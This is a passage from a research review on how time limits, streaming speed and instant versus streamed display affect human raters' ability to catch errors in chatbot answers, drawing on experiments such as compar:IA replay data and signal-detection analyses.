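For text, the closest experiment with two time limits tested how well people judge documents not written by AI. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people in the United States to imagine they sat on a city council. In the scenario, a company had contaminated the city's water and was offering to pay for a clean-up if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants had to read seven documents, including a map, a leaked cost estimate and a campaign pamphlet, and write an essay defending their decision.

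One group had 10 minutes and the other had 30. In an early trial without a time limit, people took 20 minutes on average. Within each group, some participants could consult a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o throughout the task, some only in the first third, some only in the last third, and some not at all.

When time ran out, participants saw the documents' titles and rated each document's relevance, trustworthiness and the side it took. Zhi and colleagues compared these ratings with the correct answers to calculate an "evaluation" score. Participants also judged whether eight statements about facts in the documents were true or false. The table gives the average of the four chatbot conditions.

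| Share correct | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 41% | 51% |
| Trustworthiness | 32% | 39% |
| Side taken | 33% | 41% |
| Evaluation score (all three) | 35% | 43% |
| Statements about facts | 51% | 57% |

Time had a statistically significant effect on the evaluation score (F(1,381) = 23.29, p < 0.001). F compares the difference between the two time conditions with the variation among people within the same condition. If time made no difference, F would average about 1 and exceed 3.9 only one time in twenty. The effect was modest, with time accounting for about 6% of the variation in scores that the other factors in the analysis don't explain.

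Tripling the time to 30 minutes raised the evaluation score by only about a fifth. Participants still got fewer than half of the ratings right, while random guessing among the three possible answers would get about a third right. The scores were low partly because "I don't know" and "I didn't read this" both counted as wrong. Some of the gain may therefore come from participants opening more documents without judging each one any better. In industrial inspection terms, this would be an improvement in search but not in decision.

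Zhi and colleagues say they randomly assigned access to the chatbot, but they don't make clear whether they also randomly assigned the time limit. The longer version paid $8 instead of $4, in line with its length, and may have attracted slightly different people. The effect of time is therefore less certain than in the image experiment. The task also differed from a rater's job because participants spent their time on an essay and answered the rating questions afterwards.

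The essay scores suggest that extra time helps people less when they rely on an AI assistant. Markers awarded points for valid arguments, references to documents and comments on their reliability. People without a chatbot scored 2.75 with 10 minutes and 5.76 with 30, a gain of about three points. People who had the chatbot throughout scored 3.49 with 10 minutes and 4.71 with 30, a gain of just over one. With 30 minutes, they also rated the trustworthiness of only 34% of the documents correctly, compared with 44% for people without a chatbot. Raters who use AI to check an answer might also gain little from a longer time limit, although nobody in this experiment was checking AI answers for errors.

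Participants' opinions of their own critical thinking differed only slightly between conditions, far less than their essays did. Raters' confidence may therefore be an unreliable way to decide whether a time limit is long enough.

Some experiments put people under time pressure while they work with AI output. Zhi and colleagues mention two, by Cao and colleagues and by Swaroop and colleagues, on whether people accept an AI's recommendation when they are in a hurry. Acceptance rates show how well people catch the AI's errors only if the researchers also count how often people accept wrong recommendations. Wen and colleagues set limits of three and ten minutes in a study of how training on human judgements changes a model.

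### How long different questions take

Timing records from real rating work show which questions take raters longest. In *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information* (2024), Bulian, Schäfer and colleagues had raters with a relevant education judge answers to questions about climate change. Seven language models generated the answers in September and October 2023, and most answers were three or four sentences long. Raters first judged presentation (style, clarity, correct language and tone) and then content (accuracy, specificity, completeness and whether the answer conveyed uncertainty properly).

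As a group, the content questions took longer than the presentation questions. Raters had already read the answer when they reached the content questions, so the time spent first reading it doesn't explain the difference. But accuracy was the quickest of the four content questions, and raters spent longer deciding whether an answer was complete, specific or suitably uncertain.

This seems to conflict with the idea that factual errors take longest to find, but the study's design helps explain it. Bulian and colleagues allowed raters to consult outside sources briefly but advised them against extensive research, and few judgements took longer than a minute. Raters also saw a GPT-4 critique of the answer, which for the content questions could include quotations from Wikipedia. They could judge accuracy quickly by relying on the critique or on what they already knew. Completeness is harder to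 judge this way, because a rater has to work out what a full answer would contain.

Quick judgements can also be wrong. In a separate test, Bulian and colleagues planted one problem in each of 30 answers and had each answer rated three times without the AI critique. At least one of the three ratings identified the problem in 83% of the answers, at least two did in 60%, and all three did in 33%. This works out to about 59% of individual ratings identifying the planted problem. The test had no time limits, so it cannot show whether slower raters found more.

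Raters also took longer to give low scores than high ones, partly because they had to name the problem whenever they gave one of the two lowest scores. But the pattern also held among the higher scores, which required no explanation, and a score of 1 took longer than a score of 2. Raters chose their own pace, so this does not show that time pressure changes scores, but it suggests how it could. If criticism takes longer than approval, a rater who is short of time can save time by approving borderline answers. That would raise the criterion and lower both hits and false alarms, and the rater would also miss any flaws they never reached.

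### The timers raters describe

Workers' accounts of time pressure describe the conditions some raters face, but they can't be used to measure how many flaws raters miss, because raters can't count errors they didn't notice. To find out how many more flaws raters miss because of a time limit, someone would have to give them output with known flaws under different limits.

Salomons described pressure both from the timer and from the platform's automatic calculation of his performance, which was based on the time he spent on each task. He considered himself quick with a computer but still had to rush, and he thought fixed time limits rewarded the wrong thing in work that required accuracy. His account is one man's recollection on a personal blog. If other platforms score speed the same way, the extra time a critical rating takes would count against the rater.

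The survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity suggests that inadequate training is an obstacle as well as short time limits. The data workers complained about estimated task times, and 87% said that they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. A longer limit would do little to help a rater who does not know the subject and has no source to consult. The organisations recruited respondents through social media and workers' networks between April and July 2025, so people with grievances may have been more likely to reply.

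The three-minute deadlines for Google's Bard raters appear in documents shared with Bloomberg as well as in workers' recollections. The raters had to assess answers on subjects from medication doses to state laws without specific expertise, according to the Bloomberg report quoted in OSnews' *Google's AI chatbot is trained by humans who say they're overworked*. Three minutes is probably enough to notice a badly formatted table, but much less likely to be enough to find and read a state's law, especially as raters also had to apply the convoluted instructions in the documents.

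Raters of Google's later products have made similar complaints. One told the Guardian in 2025 that she felt pressure to work faster while handling sensitive medical topics, including chemotherapy for bladder cancer. Futurism's article on the Guardian's investigation reports that GlobalLogic, a contractor owned by Hitachi, hired thousands of such raters in the United States at $16 to $21 an hour. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google terminates 200 AI contractors*, GlobalLogic's "super raters" needed a master's degree or a PhD. More than 200 contractors lost their jobs in 2025, and some believed it was because they had complained about pay and conditions.

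Google replied that GlobalLogic is responsible for its employees' working conditions. A spokesperson told the Guardian that raters provide outside feedback that helps Google measure how well its systems work, but that their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If this is right, Google would overestimate the quality of its products when hurried raters miss flaws, but the inaccurate ratings would not directly teach its models to repeat those flaws.

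## How the speed of streamed text affects error detection

Streaming limits how soon a rater can read each part of a response, unlike a timer, which limits the total time she can spend on it. How much streaming matters depends on whether the text arrives faster than she reads and whether the earlier words stay on screen.

### When the screen sets the pace

People who control their own reading speed slow down for rare words, awkward grammar and the ends of sentences, where they connect new information to what came before. Between 10% and 15% of their eye movements go backwards, according to figures cited in *Conscious rereading is confirmatory* (Paape and Vasishth, 2022). A display that sets the pace can disrupt these habits. Readers cannot skip ahead, and if the text appears too fast, they may understand each sentence without having time to notice that it contradicts an earlier one.

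Chatbots leave earlier words in place as they add new ones, so a reader who falls behind can catch up and reread anything she wants to check. Some speed-reading apps use rapid serial visual presentation (RSVP), in which each word replaces the previous one at the same point on the screen, so a reader cannot recover a word she missed. Reading a chatbot's stream is therefore probably easier than RSVP experiments suggest.

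Good readers with a college education read 200 to 400 words a minute, according to research cited in *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy* (Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman, 2025). Fast models write far more quickly. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini produces 133 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, according to the same paper, which is about 6,000 words a minute. The table compares different speeds for a 300-word response and a person who reads 250 words a minute.

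| Streaming speed | Time until the whole response is on screen | Words read by then | Time the reader needs to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words a minute | 180 s | 300 | 180 s |
| 300 words a minute | 60 s | 250 | 72 s |
| 600 words a minute | 30 s | 125 | 72 s |
| 6,000 words a minute | 3 s | 13 | 72 s |

At 100 words a minute, the reader has to wait for nearly every word. At the other three speeds, she always has unread text in front of her and finishes in 72 seconds, the same time a static page would take. The fastest stream finishes displaying in three seconds, so it differs from a static page only in that she can't jump ahead during those three seconds.

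Even an overloaded server can produce text faster than people read it. In *Andes*, Liu, Chung and colleagues (2024) replayed an hour of real requests on a server running a mid-sized model. When requests surged, users waited an average of 10.4 seconds for the first word, but the text then arrived at about 11 tokens a second, or roughly 500 words a minute.

### Errors reported at 100, 300 and 600 words a minute

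*Detecting Error in AI-Generated Text* (Flores Cruz, 2026), a doctoral dissertation, reports the most direct experiment on display speed and errors in AI text. Flores Cruz used a method from research on how people monitor their own understanding, in which researchers plant contradictions in a text and record which ones readers notice. Participants read AI-generated explanatory passages with either internal or external inconsistencies. In this line of research, external inconsistencies usually conflict with something the reader already knows, so they are factual errors that a rater could catch from memory.

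Each participant saw only one type of inconsistency, at only one display speed (100, 300 or 600 words a minute). Participants at 100 words a minute had a significantly higher hit rate than those at 600, and a more liberal criterion (c), meaning they needed less evidence to report an error. Sensitivity (d′), their ability to tell flawed passages from sound ones, did not differ significantly. Speed also made no difference to their attitudes towards AI. That does not settle whether speed affects votes on chatbot answers, which Chen and Zhu (2026) studied in *Worth the Wait?*.

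Flores Cruz concludes that slower presentation improved the detection of inconsistencies. It did raise the number of hits, but if sensitivity stayed the same while the criterion fell, false alarms must have risen too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that readers have a d′ of 1 at both speeds, and that c is 0.5 with fast text and 0 with slow text:

| | Fast text (c = 0.5) | Slow text (c = 0) |
|---|---|---|
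| Hit rate | 50% | 69% |
| False alarm rate | 16% | 31% |
| Flaws caught in 100 responses, 20 of them flawed | 10 | 14 |
| Sound responses wrongly reported | 13 | 25 |

With the slow display, raters catch four more flaws but raise twelve more false alarms. That makes the slow display better only if missing a flaw is more than about three times as harmful as wrongly reporting a sound response. A developer who wants a second person to check everything suspicious might accept the extra false alarms. If the reports go straight into training data, the harm from those false alarms could outweigh the benefit of catching more flaws.

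A higher criterion for reporting errors would explain the combination of results at 600 words a minute better than a failure to take in some of the flawed sentences. Participants may have been reluctant to report an error in a passage they had only half taken in. Failing to take in flawed sentences should have reduced sensitivity too. If the slow readers in the table missed a quarter of the flaws this way, their d′ would drop from 1 to 0.74.

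This argument relies on a null result, though, and d′ is hard to measure precisely. If a reader with a true d′ of 1 judges ten flawed passages and ten sound ones, the standard error of her measured d′ is about 0.6. Averaging over many readers reduces this error, but a drop from 1 to 0.74 would still be easy to miss in small groups.

Kamali and colleagues found the reverse pattern with images. Increasing viewing time from one second to five raised sensitivity and left the criterion unchanged. Their visitors received feedback after every image, which may have kept them from becoming more suspicious as they looked longer. Raters who get no feedback lack that correction if they start objecting to too much.

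In another experiment, Flores Cruz attributed the passages to a human, to an AI or to no one. The attribution did not significantly affect hit rates, sensitivity or the criterion. In exploratory analyses, people with better reading comprehension and working memory detected more errors. Working memory would be especially useful for catching internal inconsistencies, though less so if the reader can look back at the earlier statement.

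### What looking back contributes

*Don't Believe What You Read (Only Once)* (Schotter, Tran and Rayner, 2014) tested how well readers understand sentences when they cannot look back. The study tracked the eye movements of 40 students reading sentences on a screen. In some trials, the computer replaced each word with a row of x's as soon as the student's eyes had moved past it. Students understood these sentences less well than sentences that stayed visible.

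Mikulak reports in *Don't Believe What You Read Only Once* that when the text did stay visible, students understood it about equally well whether or not they looked back. Looking back may still have helped, because readers probably do it when they are having trouble, and rereading may bring them up to the level of people who had no trouble.

The x's lowered comprehension of straightforward sentences as well as ambiguous ones. Mikulak's article takes this as a sign that looking back matters for all kinds of text. But *Processing Information During Regressions*, a later eye-tracking study, points out that the x's could have lowered comprehension for other reasons, such as by distracting readers as they spread across the screen.

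The review *Regressions during Reading* describes two main explanations of what long backward eye movements are for. One is that readers return to a word because it conflicts with something later. For example, someone who reads about a fisherman looking for a bass, and then learns that a guitarist had dropped it in the lake, has to go back and reinterpret "bass" as an instrument. The other is that readers are mainly gaining time to think, and where their eyes land matters less. If readers need the earlier words, a display that removes them will cause errors however slowly it runs, but if they only need time, a slow stream could provide it between words.

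Paape and Vasishth studied rereading with short texts that contradicted themselves. In one, Rover barks at passing animals, and the next sentence calls him the most alert kitten in the neighbourhood. Participants pressed a key to reveal the text a few words at a time, at their own speed, and then judged whether it was acceptable. They could also go back to earlier text in two experiments, but not in a third. Each experiment had 100 participants. The table counts any answer other than "yes" as a rejection.

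| | Inconsistent texts rejected | Consistent texts rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Going back allowed, first experiment | 51% | 12% | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Going back allowed, second experiment | 48% | 8% | 1.35 | 0.73 |
| Going back not allowed | 48% | 11% | 1.18 | 0.64 |

Participants accepted about half of the contradictions whether or not they could go back. Those who could go back did so in only about 30% of the inconsistent texts and about 25% of the consistent ones. Yet they rated rereading very helpful, with an average of 3.38 on a scale from 1 to 4.

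A contradiction between neighbouring sentences may be a poor test of whether looking back helps, because few people will have forgotten the first sentence by the time they reach the second. In a long AI response, two conflicting figures may be several paragraphs apart. The rater may remember that there was an earlier figure but not what it was, so being able to look back should matter more.

Forgetting does not explain most of the errors people make when checking short texts. In *Text validation*, people who judged whether sentences were consistent with what they had just read overlooked almost half of the inconsistencies. When asked direct questions based on the same sentences, people were about as accurate on the inconsistent ones as on the consistent ones. They apparently knew the facts but failed to connect them. Keeping the earlier text on screen helps only if something prompts the reader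 to compare it with the new text.

### When words vanish

In *Rapid serial visual presentation* (Di Nocera, Ricciardi and Juola, 2018), about 210 Italian students read a 5,804-word magazine article and answered 49 true-or-false questions about it. One group read it normally. The other groups saw it one word at a time, at speeds labelled 250, 300, 350, 400 and 450 words a minute. Comprehension was significantly lower at the two fastest speeds, after correction for the number of comparisons.

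The actual speeds were lower than the labels, because the software showed long words for longer and paused after sentences. The "400" setting ran at 305 words a minute, about a third faster than the 226 that students averaged when reading normally. The "300" setting ran at 230, almost the same as normal reading, but the RSVP readers still scored lower than the normal readers when the two groups were compared directly (p = 0.023). That difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. If the difference is real, losing control over the text lowered scores even without a faster pace.

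RSVP may also affect details more than the general meaning. Di Nocera and colleagues describe an experiment by Benedetto and colleagues in which people read a chapter of *1984* this way at 250 words a minute. They drew inferences as well as people who read it normally, but remembered less of what it literally said. A rater reading RSVP text could likewise follow a response's argument but fail to notice that a speed-up of 2.5× had become 2.25×.

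If the words in Flores Cruz's experiment vanished one by one, participants at 600 words a minute were reading well above the speed at which Di Nocera and colleagues' students began to struggle, so we would expect lower sensitivity as well as fewer hits. If the words stayed on screen, participants could read at close to their normal speed, and it is less surprising that sensitivity held up. But a fast display might impair comprehension less for short passages than for a long article. Di Nocera and colleagues mention an experiment by Boo and Conklin in which readers still understood the gist of texts of up to 500 words at 500 words a minute.

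### Text that builds up on screen

Computer terminals in the 1980s displayed text much as chatbots do now, adding one character at a time and leaving the earlier ones in place. In *The effect of VDU text-presentation rate on reading comprehension and reading speed*, Tombaugh, Arkin and Dillon (1985) compared speeds of 15, 30, 120 and 960 characters a second with a display that showed the whole text at once. At six characters a word, including the space, these speeds equal 150, 300, 1,200 and 9,600 words a minute.

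Comprehension was highest at 30 characters a second and with the instant display. People took longer to finish at 15 characters a second than in the other conditions, which all took about the same time. This is consistent with people setting their own pace when text arrives faster than they read.

A 1985 Carleton University thesis, *The effect of V.D.U. text-presentation rate on reading speed and comprehension*, apparently describes the same experiment. Ninety psychology students took a modified version of a standard reading test. They understood least at the slowest and fastest speeds. The thesis found no evidence that slow text improves performance.

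The poor result at the fastest speed is hard to explain. A typical terminal screen held 24 lines of 80 characters and would fill in two seconds at 960 characters a second, yet students who waited those two seconds understood much less than students who got the full screen immediately. The thesis suggests hurried or incomplete reading as one factor, and rapidly appearing text might make people feel rushed. With five groups of about 18 students each, the result could also plausibly be due to chance.

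The result at the slowest speed agrees with Flores Cruz's more closely than it first appears to. A comprehension test has right and wrong answers, so students can't raise their scores just by objecting more often, and in that respect the test is more like d′ than the hit rate. Students who read at 150 words a minute did not understand more, just as Flores Cruz's participants at 100 words a minute did not become measurably better at telling flawed passages from sound ones.

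### Matching the stream to the reader

Some engineers have proposed slowing streams down to suit the reader, mainly to save computing power. *Streaming, Fast and Slow* (Xiao and Yang, 2025) describes a system that estimates how demanding each part of a response is, streams demanding parts more slowly and easy parts faster, and gives the freed capacity to other users. Xiao and Yang report savings of up to 16.8%. They tested the system with 300 people to check that it did not make the experience worse.

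They set the speed so that a chosen share of readers never has to wait for text. Reading speeds vary from person to person, and Xiao and Yang assume that their logarithms follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The required speed is then

s = exp(μ + zσ)

where z depends on the share of readers to satisfy and is 1.64 for 95%. Suppose that the median reader manages 250 words a minute on easy text and 180 on dense text, with σ = 0.3 for both. The system should stream the easy text at about 410 words a minute and the dense text at about 295. Both speeds are still 1.6 times what the median reader can manage. By design, 95% of readers get through the response no more slowly than before, so the slowdown gives them hardly any extra time to notice errors. Only the fastest readers have to wait, and this might help if they are the ones who skim.

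The system in *Andes* goes further. It holds text back on the user's device and releases it at the user's own reading speed, which Liu and colleagues put at 4.8 tokens a second on average, or about 220 words a minute. They measure success by how closely delivery follows an ideal timeline:

quality of experience = 1 − S_delay/S_whole

S_delay totals how late each token reaches the reader compared with the ideal timeline, and S_whole scales that total so the score runs from 0 to 1. Late tokens lower the score, with no credit for early ones because Liu and colleagues assume that nobody benefits from text before they are ready to read it.

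That assumption is reasonable for someone reading an answer from start to finish, but a rater might want to look at the code first, check whether the conclusion answers the question, or compare two figures. Releasing the text at the rater's reading speed would prevent this until the response was nearly complete. It could also make a careless rater less likely to skip the middle. Neither project was designed to measure how many errors readers catch, so it is unclear which effect would be larger.

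A stream slows a rater much only if it runs below her reading speed, and people dislike that. When Zhou and colleagues tried out speeds for an experiment on impressions of AI writing tools, participants found even 160 words a minute extremely slow. At 100 words a minute, the reader in the first table would spend an extra 108 seconds on a 300-word response, most of it waiting for the next word. A developer willing to pay for that time may get more from a static page, because the rater could spend it on the sentences she doubts. To test this, a study would have to give some raters a slow stream and others a static page for the same three minutes, then compare their hits and false alarms. The comparison would also show whether the extra reports at 100 words a minute come from the slow pace or from having more time.

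## Why the same answer is judged differently when streamed or shown at once

How an answer appears on screen can change both what people think of it and how long they have to check it. The best evidence comes from compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare chatbots. A software fault made the site stream some answers and show others almost instantly, and visitors judged the same text more harshly when it appeared all at once.

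### A random choice of display

*compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a site where a visitor types a prompt and two anonymous models answer it side by side. The visitor can react to individual answers or vote for the model they prefer, and then learns which models wrote the answers. The site had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026. It uses the votes and reactions to rank the models. Visitors are not paid and don't need an account.

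In March 2026, the site started reusing answers to reduce its costs. When someone entered an opening prompt that a model had recently answered for another visitor, the software chose at random between asking the model for a fresh answer and replaying a stored one. The programmers wanted replays to look like ordinary streaming, with a pause of 0.2 seconds after each piece of text, but a bug cut the pauses short. Half of the replays finished within about 0.3 seconds. Fresh answers to these prompts took a median of 4.3 seconds, and a quarter took more than 20 seconds.

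In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng used this random draw as an experiment. They identified 11,699 answers that the site could have replayed, of which it replayed 65%. For a given model and prompt, the display a visitor saw was random, so fresh and replayed answers should have been equally good on average. Replayed answers were only 1.3% longer than fresh ones, and the visitors who saw them had about as much experience with the site as other visitors.

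Replays won 22% of the 474 decisive votes (votes that were not ties) that visitors cast between a replay and a fresh answer. Chen and colleagues estimate that replaying an answer lowered its chance of winning a decisive vote by 25.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 17 to 34. In an even contest, that would lower an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 24%. If a tie counts as half a win, the estimated drop is 15.9 points. Replays did not measurably change how many visitors voted.

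Chen and colleagues also compared the results for 265 texts that had received decisive votes both as fresh answers and as replays. On average, the same text won 57% of its decisive votes when it streamed and 29% when it appeared at once. The display was not always assigned at random, but the comparison rules out differences in wording. The replay typically came about an hour after the fresh version, too soon for the text to have gone out of date.

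The site could replay an answer only if someone had already entered the same prompt, and the ten most common prompts account for 62% of the eligible answers. Many were short questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", and others were longer exercises that visitors had copied word for word. Leaving out the prompt with the most votes reduced the penalty only slightly, to 24.3 points, so no single prompt explains the result. But raters often judge answers to difficult, original questions, and the size of the penalty for those is unknown.

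### Why "incorrect" labels are not error counts

Visitors to compar:IA can add labels to their votes, such as "complete", "superficial" or "incorrect". When a text appeared as a replay, voters were 7.0 points more likely to call it incorrect and 12.2 points more likely to call it superficial than when the same text streamed. Both figures are relative to the labels voters gave the answer beside the text.

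The text contained the same errors in both displays, so the errors alone cannot explain why the labels differed. In replays, voters could have noticed more of the real errors or called more correct answers incorrect. Nobody checked whether the answers were right, so hits, false alarms and sensitivity (d′) are unknown.

Having a finished answer to read while waiting for the other does not seem to make voters more critical of it. When both answers streamed and one was slow, the answer beside the slow one received slightly more thumbs-up than usual. This is evidence against the idea that a replay helps voters find errors by letting them check it while the other answer is still appearing.

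The labels may instead follow from the vote. Visitors choose labels when they vote, so someone who prefers the other answer may tick "incorrect" to justify the choice. To estimate roughly how much this could explain, suppose voters attach "incorrect" and "superficial" only to the losing answer, and "complete" and "useful" only to the winner. Voters called 5.8% of answers incorrect on average, which would mean 11.6% of losing answers. Chen and colleagues' regression, which compared each text with itself, found that replaying a text lowered its chance of winning by 29.8 points. The lost votes alone would add about 3.5 points to the text's "incorrect" labels and take 3.5 points from its rival's, widening the gap by 6.9 points.

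| Label | Measured change when the same text was a replay | Change expected from the lost votes alone |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | −23.2 points | −23.2 points |
| Useful | −9.1 points | −21.5 points |
| Superficial | +12.2 points | +11.7 points |
| Incorrect | +7.0 points | +6.9 points |

The calculation fails for "useful", perhaps because voters also call losing answers useful. It also depends on the average label rates being shares of answers; if they are shares of votes, the expected changes are half as large. Still, it shows that "incorrect" labels could become more common without any voter finding or imagining a particular error. A developer counting errors by these labels could conclude that a model had become less accurate when only its display had changed.

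The labels also showed the opposite pattern from the error reports in Flores Cruz's experiment, where people reported more inconsistencies in slow text than in fast text. Her participants were looking for errors in one passage at a time, while compar:IA's visitors were choosing between two answers.

### Competence, effort and ease of reading

When voting on compar:IA, visitors called the instant answer incorrect more often than the streamed one. According to Chen and colleagues, the site's designers had thought that visitors might instead see faster responses as "more fluent or reliable". Chen and colleagues also cite Efendić, Van de Calseyde and Evans, who found that people consider an algorithm's predictions less accurate when it produces them slowly.

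Visitors may have preferred streamed text because it looked like the product of more work. In *The Labor Illusion*, Buell and Norton (2011) gave that name to a similar effect, which they demonstrated on simulated travel and dating websites. In one experiment, 266 people searched for a flight and received identical results. While they waited, some saw a changing list of the sites being searched, with fares added as the simulated search progressed. Others saw only a progress bar. People who saw the list rated the service's value at 5.36 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.96 for those who saw only the bar.

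Buell and Norton then had 118 people try two competing travel sites, one of which gave its results instantly. The table shows how many preferred the slower site.

| Wait on the slower site | With visible work | With a progress bar only |
|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 62% | 42% |
| 60 s | 63% | 23% |

Most people chose to wait if they could see what the site seemed to be doing. A chatbot's stream may also make it look as if work is being done, although it shows the answer itself, not a separate animation. This would explain why visitors penalised replays, since an answer that appears instantly looks as if it took no effort.

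Streamed text may also be easier to read. Zhou and colleagues tested this with 297 people who imagined they were writing stories or tourism material with an AI tool. Participants read ten passages, and the tool's continuation of each appeared in one of five ways. The researchers paired continuations and displays at random and expected no difference in judged quality. Ratings ran from −2 to 2.

| Display | Words a minute | Quality of the text | Comfort of reading |
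|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 160 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Medium | 600 | 0.96 | 1.09 |
| Fast | 6,000 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Backwards, starting with the last character | 600 | 0.67 | −0.10 |
| Characters in random order | 600 | 0.61 | −0.31 |

The medium display had the highest ratings for both comfort and quality, which fits the idea that people think better of text they can comfortably follow. But if the ratings are independent, its lead in quality over the slow display is only about 1.4 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. Its lead over the fast display is about 2.9 standard errors.

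Some participants' comments support the effort explanation instead. One said the slow display created an illusion that the computer was using more power, which led to an assumption that the response was accurate. Another thought the faster versions often lacked depth, which resembles compar:IA's "superficial" label. This impression cannot reflect a general difference between the texts, because any continuation could appear at any speed.

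The effect in Zhou and colleagues' experiment was far smaller than the one on compar:IA. A gap of 0.14 points between the medium and fast displays would lower an answer's chance of winning a direct comparison from 50% to about 45%, given how much the ratings varied and assuming they were independent. The method may explain part of the difference. Zhou and colleagues' participants rated one passage at a time and saw the questions only after the whole text had appeared. Visitors to compar:IA saw two answers together, so a contrast between the displays could affect their choice directly.

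Jin and Gong (2026) studied smaller differences between displays. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, people accepted AI responses more readily when the text appeared word by word than line by line, because they felt more immersed. The effect was weaker when people needed to understand the content, as raters do. Greater acceptance may also be undesirable in a rater. If immersion makes people more willing to accept flawed answers as well as sound ones, it raises their criterion for reporting a flaw, and they report fewer.

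### What the replay data can separate

When the site replayed only one of the two answers, the other was usually still streaming. The replayed answer might have lost because the moving text beside it held the visitor's attention or made the replayed answer seem low-effort. To test this, Chen and colleagues compared reactions to individual answers in four situations. The table's first row gives the rates when both answers were newly generated, and the other rows give changes from those rates.

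| Answer and the one beside it | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh beside fresh | 5.6% | 1.5% |
| Replay beside fresh | −3.0 points | +2.1 points |
| Replay beside replay | −1.4 points | +0.9 points |
| Fresh beside replay | −1.0 points (uncertain) | +0.3 points (uncertain) |

Replays received worse reactions even when nothing on screen was still being written, so contrast cannot fully explain the penalty. But the penalty was about twice as large when a replay appeared beside a fresh answer. Showing raters one streamed and one static response would probably distort their choice between the two. Using the same display for both would remove the contrast, but the display might still affect the scores raters gave each response separately.

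On compar:IA, the two answers appear together once both models have begun to respond. A visitor who receives one replay therefore still waits for the fresh answer to start, while a visitor who receives two replays hardly waits at all. Part of the penalty for two replays may come from this shorter wait.

The penalty was 19 points when the two answers averaged fewer than 300 characters and 48 points when they averaged more than 1,500. Either explanation could account for this difference, because readers might struggle more with a long block of text, and a long answer that appears instantly looks less like the result of work. The trend is also uncertain, since Chen and colleagues tested whether the penalty rose steadily with expected length and could not distinguish the increase from zero.

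Chen and colleagues propose an experiment to test whether people prefer text that appears at a readable pace because it suggests effort or because it is easier to read. Readers would see the same answer over the same period, either at a readable pace or mostly in a final burst. The researchers would tell half of them that software sets the pace, regardless of how much work the model did. If knowing this weakened the preference without making the text less comfortable to read, people had probably been giving credit for apparent effort. If the preference persisted, ease of reading would be the better explanation.

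Under the proposal, readers would also estimate how likely a specific claim is to be correct, in answers whose accuracy the researchers already know, before giving an overall opinion. This is the most useful part of the proposal for research on flaws because it would show whether an instant display changes what people believe about the facts or only the reasons they give for disliking an answer. If the answers included both true and false claims, researchers could also work out whether the display changes d′ or the criterion.

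### Longer waits and slower streams

If visitors gave credit for every extra second of apparent work, slower streams should win more often. Chen and colleagues tested this with 80,205 decisive votes between two streamed answers. Difficult questions often produce long, slow answers, so the team compared each answer's time with the usual time for the same model and amount of text. They also used days when a model was running slowly for other visitors, since those delays had little to do with the question.

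Slower streams gained no detectable advantage. Doubling the streaming time changed an answer's chance of winning by between −5.4 and +1.4 points. This also makes it unlikely that replays lost simply because visitors favour whichever answer finishes last.

The penalty for faster display seems to rise sharply once text appears too fast to follow. For the same model and prompt, replaying an answer cut its recorded time by a factor of more than five. If an answer lost 1.4 points each time its recorded time halved, the largest loss compatible with the slow-stream results, a replayed answer would lose only about 3 points, but the actual loss was 25.8 points. The prompts in the two analyses differed, so this comparison is rough, but moderate differences in streaming speed probably bias votes much less than the difference between streaming an answer and showing it all at once.

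A delay before the first word may work differently. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), 240 people used a chatbot based on GPT-4o for three writing or advice tasks. The wait for the first word was 2, 9 or 20 seconds and stayed the same for each participant. The text then streamed at 25 tokens a second for everyone. After the last task, participants rated the responses as a whole on seven qualities, each from 1 to 7.

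People who waited 2 seconds rated the chatbot's responses 5.76 for thoughtfulness on average, compared with 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20. They also rated the responses less useful than people who waited 9 seconds did (6.19 against 6.44). Waiting time had no significant effect on the other five ratings, including trust and how well the chatbot understood the task. With seven ratings, at least one may differ by chance. After a strict correction for this, the effect on thoughtfulness (p = 0.007) is still just significant, but the effect on usefulness (p = 0.028) is not.

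Of the 140 participants who noticed a delay, 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing, and 14% suspected a technical problem. Washington Square News (2026) quotes Tan saying that designers who wanted a model to seem more powerful than it is "could just make it slow". But in her experiment, people who waited longer were no more willing to trust the information, and slower streams on compar:IA won no extra votes. The researchers did not plant errors in the answers, so the ratings can't show whether people who waited longer noticed more or fewer of them.

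Waiting can also reduce how much people test a chatbot. On compar:IA, doubling the time for the first pair of answers lowered the chance that a visitor asked a second question by about 1.3 percentage points, from 23%. Most of the drop came from the slowest fifth of conversations. Slower replies also made people less likely to continue in the 4.4 million replies that Chen and colleagues analysed from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, but most of that drop was between the fastest tenth of replies and the second-fastest. Some of these people may have stopped because they already had what they needed. But a follow-up question can expose an error that isn't apparent in the first answer, so raters who choose how long to continue a conversation may find fewer of a slow model's flaws.

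## Judging spans, sentences or whole responses

A rater can judge a response as a whole, judge each sentence, or mark each faulty phrase. Judging smaller units makes the rater attend to every part of the response and shows where each flaw is. But the rater can overlook conflicts between distant parts, and cannot highlight an omission.

### What small units show and hide

Suppose a 20-sentence response gives the maximum dose of a drug as four tablets a day in sentence 3 and as six in sentence 17. The passage from sentence 3 to sentence 17 is 15 sentences long, so a rater who sees fewer than 15 sentences at a time never has both doses on screen.

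If a window of w sentences slides down a response of n sentences, the share of sentence pairs that ever appear together is

(w − 1)(2n − w) / [n(n − 1)]

If raters read a 20-sentence response through a window that moves one sentence at a time, they see 37% of its sentence pairs together with a five-sentence window and 71% with a ten-sentence window. Raters who see one sentence at a time see no pairs together. If the response gives two different doses, they might still remember the first when they reach the second, but many evaluations have presented single sentences in random order, mixed with sentences from other texts.

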